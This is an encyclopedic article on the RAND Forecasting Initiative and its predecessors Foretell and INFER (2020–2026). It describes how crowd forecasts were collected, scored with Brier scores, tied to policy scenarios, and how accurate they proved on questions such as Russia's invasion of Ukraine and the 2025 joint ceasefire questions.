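# The RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors, Foretell and INFER (2020–2026)

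## How the project worked and who ran it

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) was a crowd forecasting programme in the United States. From 2020 to 2026, it asked several thousand people to estimate the probabilities of future events in technology, security and world politics, and it passed the combined estimates to policymakers and researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started the project as a pilot called Foretell. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland took over in January 2022 and renamed it INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, took over in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. A company called Cultivate Labs built and ran the platform throughout.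 The project has closed, and the RFI website is now a read-only archive.

### From a question to a crowd forecast

Crowd forecasters each estimate the probability of an event, and a simple rule combines their estimates into one number. Individual errors partly cancel if people do not all err in the same direction. The question has to be narrow enough that everyone can agree afterwards on the answer.

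One such question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of ASML's lithography sales will be to the United States* (2022), opened on 31 March 2022. ASML is a Dutch company that leads the world in photolithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuits onto silicon, and the United States was then trying to build more chip factories of its own. Participants had four ranges to choose from: under 5 percent, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15. The staff had specified in advance that they would decide the answer using a pie chart of sales by shipping destination on page 9 of ASML's investor presentation for the full year. Sixty-two people made 332 forecasts before the question closed on 1 January 2023, and on 25 January the staff resolved it as 5 to 10 percent.

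Each participant divided 100 percent probability among a question's possible answers and added a short written rationale with links to any useful sources. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) asked participants to return several times a month to revise their forecasts, and noted that the most accurate forecasters updated more often than average. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) reported that INFER had added a "pre-mortem" field to the form, where forecasters explained why they might be wrong. By September 2024, the rules allowed participants to use chatbots for research if they named the model, but administrators could delete rationales that a chatbot appeared to have written, because government readers received the rationales in regular reports.

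The platform combined all current individual forecasts into a crowd forecast. Initially it took their mean, so if three people put an event at 90, 80 and 40 percent, the crowd forecast was 70 percent. In INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the staff promised to move to more sophisticated methods, such as giving more weight to people with the best records. RAND's staff repeated the promise two years later in almost the same words. The archive's charts use an unspecified "primary aggregation method", so it is unclear whether or when weighting replaced the mean.

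Under RAND, most questions began as requests from RAND researchers and the policymakers they supported, which the staff broke down into narrower questions. Forecasters could also propose questions and vote on each other's proposals, though an administrator made the final decision on proposals submitted through the RAND Forecasting Initiative suggestion page. The staff kept sole discretion over how questions were resolved, which left some room for judgement in borderline cases, but for many questions they pointed to an outside source, as they did with ASML.

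Anyone could apply to join, even without a background in the subject. The staff selected Pro Forecasters for their past accuracy and assigned them to priority questions. There were 86 Pro Forecasters in 2022, 85 in 2023 according to INFER's *Looking back* (2023), and 50 in 2024. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* put their pay at a few hundred dollars a month. Team Leads received a smaller payment for recruiting and running teams of forecasters.

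### How the project scored forecasts

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. Himmelstein (2021) writes it as a sum over the K possible answers to a question:

BS = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_K − o_K)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to an answer, and o is 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, with all the probability on a wrong answer, scores 2. The score for the last crowd forecast before the ASML question closed is calculated as follows.

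| ASML's sales to the United States | Final crowd forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 0.07 | 0 | 0.0049 |
| 5% to under 10% | 0.83 | 1 | 0.0289 |
| 10% to 15% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Over 15% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | | | 0.0439 |

(The forecasts add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) Someone who had no idea of the answer and gave each range 25 percent would have scored 0.75. The crowd's 0.044 is far better, but it covers only the last forecast before the question closed, when the year was over and most of the evidence was in. It does not show how well the crowd did in April.

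A raw Brier score is also a poor guide to skill when people choose their own questions, since anyone can get scores near 0 by answering only easy ones. The project's leaderboards therefore ranked people by relative Brier score, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's FAQ defines as a measure of accuracy compared with the crowd. INFER had called it "Net Brier Points". A score below zero means that the forecaster did better than the crowd on the same questions. For example, one forecaster's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative showed −0.214 on a question about deaths in the conflict between Cambodia and Thailand and +0.083 on one about coups in Africa. Fourteen of the twenty most recent scores there were within 0.02 of zero, so this person's accuracy hardly differed from the crowd's on most questions, and the few exceptions determined the overall result.

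These scores accumulated across questions. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) charts the Pro Forecasters' results, which rise or fall as each question resolves. A person's leaderboard rank therefore depended on how many questions they had answered as well as how accurately.

The rules in the FAQ imply that the platform scored forecasts day by day. Only a person's last forecast each day counted, and someone who quit a question received no scores for the days that followed. (In 2022, forecasters could not quit a question.) The FAQ contains no formula for averaging the daily scores and no information on whether the project scored ordered answers differently. The second omission matters for questions like the one about ASML, whose answers run from low to high. Suppose two people each gave the true range 17 percent, but one put the remaining 83 percent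 on "under 5" and the other put it on "over 15". The plain formula gives both of them 1.38, although the first was one range away from the truth and the second was two. Some scoring rules would give the first person a better score.

### Roots in the intelligence community's tournaments

Much of this method predated the project. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe two crowdsourcing efforts that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2010 and 2020. One was an internal prediction market, where intelligence officers traded on outcomes with play money and the price served as the probability. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries* that Cultivate Labs wrote the software. The other effort was an algorithm for prediction polls, in which people state their probabilities directly, as they did in the project. The algorithm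 came out of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency.

Unlike ACE, Foretell started with the large questions that policymakers cared about. IARPA ran ACE to learn how accurately crowds could forecast geopolitics, so its tournaments needed many questions that were easy to write and resolve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that this made the questions less relevant to policy. Samotin and colleagues found that the intelligence community had also struggled to work crowd forecasts into its analytic products.

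### Foretell and INFER, 2020–2023

CSET announced the pilot, led by Michael Page, on 8 June 2020. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) states that the aim was to learn what "the technology-security landscape" would look like in 2025, using forecasts that staff could check within three to eighteen months. The first scoring season had already begun on 24 February 2020.

By the end of January 2022, more than 2,000 people had taken part in the pilot. On 31 January, Adam Russell, chief scientist at ARLIS, told them that it was now part of a larger programme. Russell (2022) wrote in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that US government policymakers would define the questions, beginning with American competitiveness in fields such as AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. ARLIS was well placed for this as one of 14 university research centres affiliated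 with the Department of Defense. Russell told Maryland Today that "expertise is not a good predictor of being right", and he also wanted to study how far a large group with little training in a subject could make up for that.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for "two forecasting platforms" led by Russell. Good Ventures dates the award to September 2021, four months before the announcement, in *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*.

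Besides the public site, the project planned a platform for people inside the government. It probably never opened, though the evidence is not entirely consistent. Russell wrote in January 2022 of "multiple forecasting sites to be operated", and that August INFER's FAQ described separate platforms for participants inside and outside the government as if both were already running. In December, however, INFER's staff promised an internal site for the whole government in 2023, and their review of that year does not mention one. When RAND took over, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) described INFER as a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future". The review and the RAND description are stronger evidence than the FAQ, because INFER's staff and RAND would have had every reason to mention a working government site. There is no known public record of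 a launch under RAND either.

### RAND and the closure, 2024–2026

RAND and Cultivate Labs became partners in February 2024. The INFER name stayed in use until September, when RAND launched the RFI and opened the forecasting to its own staff. RAND placed the project in its Global and Emerging Risks division and listed Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo as directors. It wanted the RFI to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions" (RAND, 2025). RAND also hired six Pro Forecasters as "adjuncts" to work alongside its analysts. The division thanks many philanthropic supporters, including Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but does not specify who paid for the RFI.

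The project closed between 18 March and 1 August 2026. On 12 March, a RAND press release about the division's new director still listed the Forecasting Initiative among the division's activities (RAND, 2026). On 18 March the platform was still live, with sign-up and login buttons and a 2026 season. By 1 August the archive had replaced it. The archive's notice does not give a date or reason for the closure, and RAND appears to have published no explanation elsewhere. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March but continued to make some forecasting grants through other funds. Nothing on record links that decision to RAND's.

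The archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 rationales over seven seasons. The project published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Far fewer than 3,433 people were active in any one year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's season tables ranked 152 people for 2020, 397 for 2021, 450 for 2022, 375 for 2023 and 167 for 2024. The number of forecasts peaked in 2023, a year after the number of people ranked. It was more than 33,000 in 2022, about 30 percent higher in 2023, and 32,565 in 2024.

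The question counts are harder to reconcile. INFER said its Pro Forecasters made forecasts on 233 questions in 2022, and the next two annual reviews give 115 and 124. Those three years add up to 472, more than the 409 given for the whole project. Some questions ran across two seasons, and the staff may have counted the parts of others separately, such as when one question covered each of the next four quarters.

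## Turning broad policy questions into forecasts

Policymakers usually want to know about things too broad to resolve as forecasting questions. Anyone can look up how much the United States and China trade, but "US-China tensions" is too broad to have resolution criteria. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) calls this gap "the problem of measurement". Philip Tetlock, whose team won the ACE tournament, had proposed closing it with clusters of short-term questions whose answers would together make one side of a larger debate more or less plausible. CSET built Foretell around a simplified version of this idea. In 2020, CSET staff decided which short-term questions were relevant to the larger one, and in 2021 they asked outside experts to help.

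### Three scenarios for 2025

The staff started from two uncertainties: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall by 2025, and whether the AI industry would grow or shrink. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) described three of the four combinations. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and a booming AI industry hires remote workers around the world. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the industry booms while tensions rise, and companies fight the government over limits on trade and hiring. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy deteriorates and AI research comes to depend on defence money. After consulting experts, CSET left out the fourth combination, falling tensions and a shrinking industry, because it seemed unlikely.

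Each scenario had predictors, which were trends that should appear early if the world were heading toward that scenario. Each predictor had one or more measures. For rising tensions, *Future Indices* used four: trade between the United States and China, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Japanese air force sorties against Chinese aircraft.

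The staff then made two forecasts of every measure. One was a projection from past data by exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent values more weight. The other came from the crowd. They divided the gap between the two by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval and called the result the "trend departure":

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the confidence interval

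They reversed the sign when a fall in the measure was evidence for the predictor, as a fall in trade was for tensions. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 142 ÷ 156, or 0.9.

Dividing by the interval's width puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale, and gives a surprise more weight in a series that is usually steady. In 2019 trade had fallen $109 billion short of its projection, a smaller gap, yet that scored 1.5 because the interval was then only $71 billion wide. The 2019 drop widened the next interval, so a long slump in trade would tend to register less and less, even if tensions stayed high.

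The four measures of tension scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.6. *Future Indices* gives five such predictors, each counting for or against a scenario.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US-China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Rising Defense Department investment in AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
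| Rising commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Rising migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | For | Against | No bearing |
| Growing remote tech economy | 5.2 | Against | For | No bearing |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were closely matched, though commercial investment provided mild evidence for Tense Economic-Security Balance. They did not combine the predictors into one score per scenario. They argued that with so few measures, a second round of averaging would magnify any errors in how they had chosen and weighted them.

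That caution mattered more than they acknowledged, because their discussion of the results omits the largest number in the table, the 5.2 for remote work. Averaging the predictors with equal weights, counting each as positive or negative according to the scenario, would put Virtually Integrated first at 0.86, though they ranked it last. Tense Economic-Security Balance would score 0.33 and Domestic & Securitized −0.86. The remote-work figure accounts for nearly all of these differences.

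One reason to discount it is that it came from a single measure, the percentage of job advertisements for software engineers that allowed remote work. Another is that the pandemic would have pushed that percentage up regardless of US-China relations. Both are judgements about what the measure means, which the crowd's forecasts cannot provide.

The 5.2 was not a data error either, although the question behind it contained one. The staff voided the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020) because they had told forecasters that the figure for the third quarter of 2020 was 11.6 percent when it was 8.4. They posted the wrong figure on 20 October, the day after the brief's release, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*. When the staff reissued the question in 2021, the answer for that year's third quarter was between 9.5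 and 12 percent. Remote work had kept growing, by more than the crowd thought most likely.

### When two measures of tension disagree

The measures of tension did not move together in later data. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021), trade in 2020 was $560.1 billion, about halfway between the $491 billion that *Future Indices* reported as the crowd's forecast and the $622 billion that past data implied. In 2022 it exceeded $650 billion, more than the staff had projected for 2021. Anyone who followed only this measure would have concluded that tensions were easing.

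American opinion suggested greater tension. In mid-2020, 73 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. residents will have an unfavorable view of China* (2020) resolved at more than 80 percent for 2022. A different measure of trade would also have changed the signal. ChinaFile reports that China's share of US imports fell from 22 percent in mid-2018 to 17 percent by the end of 2022. Total trade depends on prices and consumer demand as well as on politics. The staff told forecasters in background notes that the pandemic had reduced it, so the crowd's low forecasts probably partly reflected COVID-19 rather than political tension.

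Page and colleagues argued that technical choices, such as the smoothing algorithm, were not a serious concern because they were looking only for big changes, which should show up regardless. This argument holds fairly well for weights. When they gave trade half the weight in the tension predictor and the Japanese sorties a tenth, the result rose from 0.6 to 0.8 but its direction did not change. The argument holds much less well for the choice of measures, since replacing total trade with import share can reverse the conclusion.

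### From chip equipment to a scenario

The same difficulty arises when the crowd forecasts a question correctly. In December 2020, Saif Khan and Michael Page published four scenarios for the semiconductor industry on CSET's Foretell blog. The scenarios depend on whether China can get the foreign chips it needs, and whether it can get the foreign manufacturing equipment it needs to make advanced chips itself.

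| | China can buy foreign equipment | Export controls limit equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy foreign chips** | I: China imports chips while it builds its own industry | II: China stays dependent on imported chips |
| **Export controls limit chips** | III: China makes more of its own chips | IV: China loses access to advanced chips |

One measure of access to equipment was the percentage of the top five producers' revenue that came from China. These were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) opened on 4 December 2020 and closed the following April. Sixty-three forecasters gave a 44 percent probability to the range from 25 to 30 percent, which proved correct, and 29 percent to the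 range above it. An even split across the five ranges would have given each 20 percent.

The crowd did reasonably well, but it is hard to say what a policymaker should have concluded. A high share suggests that China can still buy equipment, as it can in both scenario I and scenario III. Telling those two apart requires a measure of access to chips. Khan and Page also did not specify what share would count as high, so a result between 25 and 30 percent does not by itself favour any of the four scenarios.

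The share can also change for reasons unrelated to export controls. Khan and Page noted that Chinese chipmakers might buy more equipment if they received larger state subsidies. Chinese companies that expected controls might stock up early, raising the share just before access was cut. A boom in chip factory construction in Taiwan or South Korea would lower China's share even if its own purchases stayed the same.

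Khan and Page listed this measure among seven, four of which were for equipment: China's total imports, US exports to China, the revenue share, and changes in export policy. Only the last tracks policy directly. Using several measures helps if their errors have different causes, but subsidies or stockpiling would raise the first three together, so they would seem to confirm each other.

The archive records how well the crowd forecast the revenue share, but there is no comparable score for Khan and Page's judgements that the share indicates access to equipment and that this access is one of the two things that matter most. Better forecasts would not have revealed an error in either judgement.

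### Asking experts about the Pentagon and Silicon Valley

Page and colleagues had hoped that friction between the Defense Department and the tech industry would be one of the trends that distinguished their two leading scenarios. In 2021 CSET ran a separate "issue campaign" on the relationship between the two. This time the staff interviewed experts before writing the questions. Page argued in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (2021) that forecasts are of no use to policymakers if the way a broad question is broken down does not match how they think about the problem.

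Seventeen people with a professional interest in the subject took the survey. They included current or former staff of the Defense Department, Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic, and CSET had looked for people likely to disagree. In interviews, CSET staff asked what a better or worse relationship would look like. They also asked the experts to imagine that in five years the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to explain why.

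The staff used the answers to identify two signs of a good relationship: contracts between the department and tech companies, and the department's access to people with technical skills. They also identified six factors that might affect the relationship, such as protests by tech workers and Chinese military aggression. They then chose 19 measures to represent these signs and factors. They dropped a twentieth, an index of geopolitical risk, because its method had changed substantially.

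The experts weighted the factors loosely, by stating in a survey whether an increase in each would improve or worsen the relationship, and how strongly. Eighty-two percent thought that more Chinese military aggression would improve it, so *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021) treated this as the most important factor. Seventy-six percent thought that more protests would worsen it. CSET used the majority view to decide whether a high forecast was good or bad news, but did not turn the answers into numerical weights or a single index.

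Ten of the experts expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to worsen. Their estimates of the chance that Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months ranged from 1 to 71 percent. Their estimates of the chance of a protest at a big tech company against its defence work within a year ranged from 8 to 95 percent. The crowd's forecasts, from 382 people by early November 2021, were 15 percent for the first event and 25 percent for the second.

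Page compared the ten optimists with the other seven and found statistically significant differences on three measures.

| Measure | Optimists | Other experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big tech companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Their annual Defense Department contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

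The crowd agreed with the less optimistic group each time. It was more optimistic than both groups on some other measures, including protests and the number of military prototypes that would lead to large purchases.

This settled less than the report's title suggests. The two groups were very small, and with 19 measures, about one significant difference would be expected by chance if Page used the usual 5 percent threshold. The revenue result also has no clear bearing on the larger question, because the experts disagreed about whether a strong tech sector is good for the relationship. Twenty-four percent thought it would help, 29 percent thought it would hurt, and the rest expected no effect. All those who thought it would help were optimists. Knowing the companies' future revenue would not resolve this disagreement about cause and effect. Page suggested that the experts debate how a stronger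 sector would affect the relationship.

An arbiter also has to be more reliable than the people in dispute, and nobody yet knew whether the crowd was more reliable on these questions. Its forecast of the companies' revenue was not very stable. By the time the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021) closed in August 2022, the crowd's forecast for mid-2024 had dropped from $2.3 trillion to $1.94 trillion, a bigger change than the difference between the two groups of experts. The question's page lists the question as still awaiting resolution.

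The five years ended in 2026, and the optimists now look more accurate about contracts. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a "remarkable expansion in the defense-tech sector" and growing Pentagon business for Silicon Valley. This is only a rough test, because CSET's definition of Silicon Valley excluded companies that depend on defence contracts. Still, the crowd quite possibly sided with the experts who were wrong about the larger question.

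Page acknowledged some of the limits. Several experts had mentioned influences that are hard to measure, such as AI regulation and the Defense Department's culture, and he recommended combining forecasts with qualitative methods like scenario planning. He also argued that the exercise was useful even to people who did not trust the crowd, because it recorded what everyone had expected. Soon after the survey, for example, new data showed investment in private tech companies far above any of the experts' forecasts. Without the record, the experts might not have noticed how surprising this was.

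He proposed conditional forecasts as the next step, in which the crowd would forecast a measure both with and without a policy. The difference would be the policy's expected effect. This would bring some of the disputed claims about cause and effect into the forecasts themselves. Foretell had already tried something similar with the 2020 election. In CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, the crowd expected 68 percent of Americans to have an unfavourable view of China in 2022 if Joe Biden won, and 74 percent if Donald Trump did. Biden won and the figure was over 80 percent, so the error was at least twice the size of the predicted effect. The staff closed the Trump version after the election because its answer could never be known.

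In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman describe a later method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. It also breaks scenarios down into forecasting questions, but has analysts revisit the breakdown when an answer is surprising or contradicts a key assumption.

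## What the resolved questions show about accuracy

### Sixteen questions against a projection

By March 2021, 16 Foretell questions about measures with historical data had resolved. CSET used them to test whether the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than CSET's own projections. For each measure, the staff calculated how far the crowd's mean forecast and the actual result each departed from the trend. The projection's error was the size of the actual result's departure, and the crowd's error was the gap between the two departures.

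For trade with China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with a confidence interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. As a fraction of the interval's width, the actual figure's departure from the projection was (560 − 635) ÷ 151, or −0.5, and the crowd forecast's was −0.8. The crowd's forecast was too low, but its error of 0.3 was smaller than the projection's 0.5.

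Across all 16 measures, the crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was closer on nine measures and the projection on two. CSET counted the other five as ties because the two errors differed by less than 0.1.

| Measure | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast | Projection's error | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering jobs allowing remote work | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
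| O-1 visas going to Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| AI news articles about privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Jobs requiring machine-learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Negative framing of facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| New funding for private tech companies | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

CSET hoped to build a tool that would automatically flag departures from trend for policymakers, and it counted only departures of at least 0.3. By that standard, 12 of the measures left their trend, and the crowd had forecast a departure in the right direction for eight of them. The crowd raised no false alarms on the four measures that stayed on trend. Two of the four departures it missed were drops in funding for facial recognition and in bad press about it, both of which it had expected to stay on trend.

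This is encouraging, but 16 questions are too few to prove much. CSET wrote that the crowd "significantly outperformed" the projection but didn't report a statistical test. If the two methods were equally good, a split of nine to two or wider would still happen by chance about one time in 15. That calculation treats the questions as independent, which they were not, because the pandemic affected many of them at once. The first three measures in the table account for about two-thirds of the crowd's lead. Without them, the mean errors would be roughly 0.25 for the crowd and 0.35 for the projection.

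The projection was also easy to beat because it used only past data, whereas the forecasters knew there was a pandemic. Some forecasters may also have seen part of the outcome, because several questions stayed open during the period they covered. For questions where this risk seemed high, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast using an earlier date and found no material difference. It also decided to close future questions before the period they covered began.

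Dividing the error by the confidence interval can make a large miss look small. The crowd expected the Defense Department to spend $94.6 million on AI grants in the third quarter of 2020, but it spent $41.3 million. After the division, the error is 0.3, the same as for trade with China, where the crowd was only 9 percent off.

### Individual questions about AI and politics

The choice of measure matters just as much when the crowd does well. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills* (2020) covered July to September 2020 and was open from 29 May to 1 October, with 68 forecasters. They gave a 38 percent probability to the correct range, 35,000 to 50,000 postings, and 34 percent to the range below it. CSET's analysis gives the crowd an error of 0.0 because the middle of its forecast was almost exactly right. Unlike that error, the Brier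 score takes into account that the crowd was quite unsure of its estimate. It was 0.53, compared with 0.80 for an even split across the five ranges.

A question about GPT-5 has a much better final score but is less informative. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, INFER asked whether the company would make its successor available to the public that year, not counting updates such as GPT-4.5. The final crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* was 2 percent, and OpenAI did not release the model in 2023. The Brier score of 0.0008 is close to perfect, but, as with the ASML question, it covers only the last forecast, when little time was left for a release. OpenAI's chief executive had also denied that work on GPT-5 had begun, so "no" was a reasonable guess from the start.

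Forecasting months before a deadline is harder, and the crowd's record on three such questions is mixed. In the first half of 2021, a crowd of 180 people put a 59 percent probability on the United States returning to compliance with the Iran nuclear deal by the end of the year, but it did not return. The crowd also gave a 44 percent chance that the chipmaker NVIDIA would acquire the chip designer Arm by 31 March 2022, but the companies abandoned the deal that February. It gave an 85 percent chance that Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022, which he did. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.70, 0.39 and 0.05, respectively. Their average, 0.38, is only modestly better than the 0.50 for answering 50 percent every time.

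### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

A forecaster proposed the question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?*, which opened on 10 December 2021, when Ukrainian officials estimated that more than 90,000 Russian troops were at the border. Four days later, the staff clarified that an invasion meant at least 50,000 Russian troops entering Ukraine, including the separatist areas of Donbas but not Crimea. The question attracted 174 forecasters, almost three times the average for older questions, who made 736 forecasts. The final crowd forecast was 89 percent.

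That figure overstates how much warning the crowd gave. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and the question closed on 28 February, so participants had four days to revise their forecasts after the war started. The forecast in December and January is the one that matters for a policymaker.

Shortly after the invasion, Scott Alexander discussed a chart by the forecaster Clay Graubard that compared several platforms, in *Ukraine Warcasting* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described INFER's forecast as "a vaguely upward-trending line the whole time" that did not react to news. By his account, then, the crowd was moving in the right direction before the invasion. He did not give the line's level, so his description doesn't show whether INFER's crowd considered an invasion more likely than not by January.

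Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* reports that its crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 35 percent on 12 December to 52 percent on 18 January, 65 percent on 12 February, 75 percent on 19 February and 89 percent just before the invasion. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, was still at 36 percent on 14 February. Alexander cautioned that the platforms' questions differed slightly, for example in their end dates.

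He did not know why INFER's line was so smooth. A likely reason is that the platform's average included everyone's current forecast, even those of people who had not revisited the question for weeks. Participants made an average of only about four forecasts each over 80 days, so when news broke, the few who updated promptly would have moved the average only a little. This would also explain why the crowd forecast was only 89 percent four days into a full-scale invasion. A crowd forecast that moves slowly is less likely to overreact to rumours, but it works poorly as a warning.

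### The joint ceasefire questions

In March 2025, RFI, Metaculus and Glimt, a platform run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, simultaneously asked their forecasters two questions about a ceasefire in Ukraine. All three used the same wording, which made the comparison fairer than the one before the invasion. The first question asked when a ceasefire would take effect, and the answer was "Not before 2026" (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict*, 2025).

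The RAND Forecasting Initiative published the three crowds' forecasts for 31 March and 8 May. The Brier scores below are calculated from those forecasts and the outcome.

| Platform | Forecasters | "Not before 2026", 31 March | "Not before 2026", 8 May | Brier score, 31 March | Brier score, 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFI | 77 | 61% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Glimt | 1,608 | 56% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
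| Metaculus | 47 | 26% | 47% | 0.73 | 0.38 |

RFI's crowd was the most accurate on both dates, slightly ahead of Glimt, a Swedish crowd about twenty times its size. On 31 March the Metaculus crowd did barely better than an even split over the four remaining answers, which would have scored 0.75. Forecasters on RFI and Glimt stressed in their rationales Russia's resistance to a comprehensive and lasting peace.

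This is the best public evidence that RFI's crowd could beat another platform's months in advance, but it comes from a single question. RFI may also have had the advantage of more experienced participants. Across the two questions, 27 percent of its forecasters were Pros, compared with 8 percent on Metaculus, which has a similar designation. Some people may have forecast on more than one platform.

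The differences had largely disappeared by the end of the year. RFI's final forecast, after 121 people had made 862 forecasts, was 98 percent for "Not before 2026". The forecast on a related question listed in Metaculus' *If a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025) was a 3 percent chance of a ceasefire before 2026. Comparing only the final forecasts would have suggested that the two crowds were equally good.

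The crowds disagreed more on the second joint question, which was how long a ceasefire would last if one began in 2025. On 31 March, Glimt's forecasters gave a 69 percent chance that it would last less than 30 days, RFI's gave 51 percent and Metaculus' gave 27 percent. The Metaculus crowd considered 91 days or more the most likely answer. By December, RFI's figure for less than 30 days had risen to 68 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

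The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *If a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025) will not show which crowd was right, because its rules required the staff to void the question if no ceasefire took effect before 2026. In May, the staff ruled that Russia's proposed Easter truce did not qualify, even if Ukraine mirrored it, because both governments had to agree to the same terms.

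### Which forecasters beat the crowd

The project published much more about how its forecasters compared with each other. In 2022, the Pro Forecasters' relative score as a team was −0.779, which INFER described as significantly more accurate than the site average. INFER reported that the score improved by 0.447 during 2023. For 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported that the Pros "outperformed the crowd consistently". It charted their cumulative score falling over the season but did not give a total in the text.

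The staff chose the Pros for their earlier accuracy, so their continued lead on new questions suggests that this accuracy was not just luck. The crowd they were measured against also included their forecasts, which probably made their lead over everyone else look smaller than it was.

It is less clear that the Pros had better judgement, because they were paid and worked much harder. In 2022, 86 Pros made nearly 20,000 of the site's roughly 33,000 forecasts, or about 230 each. The other active forecasters averaged about 16. Because the platform scored forecasts day by day, people who updated promptly would gain an advantage over a crowd forecast that lagged behind the news, as it seems to have done before the invasion of Ukraine.

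An unpaid team had an even larger lead. Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland competed as Samotsvety, and by Samotsvety's own account they won the 2020 season with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the next team. In 2021 they scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the Pro Forecasters. These scores are totals over many questions, so they don't measure the team's lead on a typical question.

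One win could have been luck. When Pineda (2020) interviewed Foretell's leaders in November 2020 for *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, more than 500 people had scores, but the project had scored only 20 questions, so some people would have come out well ahead by chance. Pineda warned that Foretell was "still a long way from being able to identify superforecasters". Luck is a much less likely explanation for a second win, by a wider margin and on new questions.

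Sempere, who was then in first place, told Pineda that the team picked two questions each week and researched them separately. Their probabilities rarely matched, and on Sundays they argued about the differences for around an hour. Sempere started from how often similar events had happened, adjusted for the details of the case, and revised his forecasts about once a week, usually by less than five percentage points. Other top forecasters described similar habits. Pineda did not interview less accurate forecasters, so many of them may have done the same.

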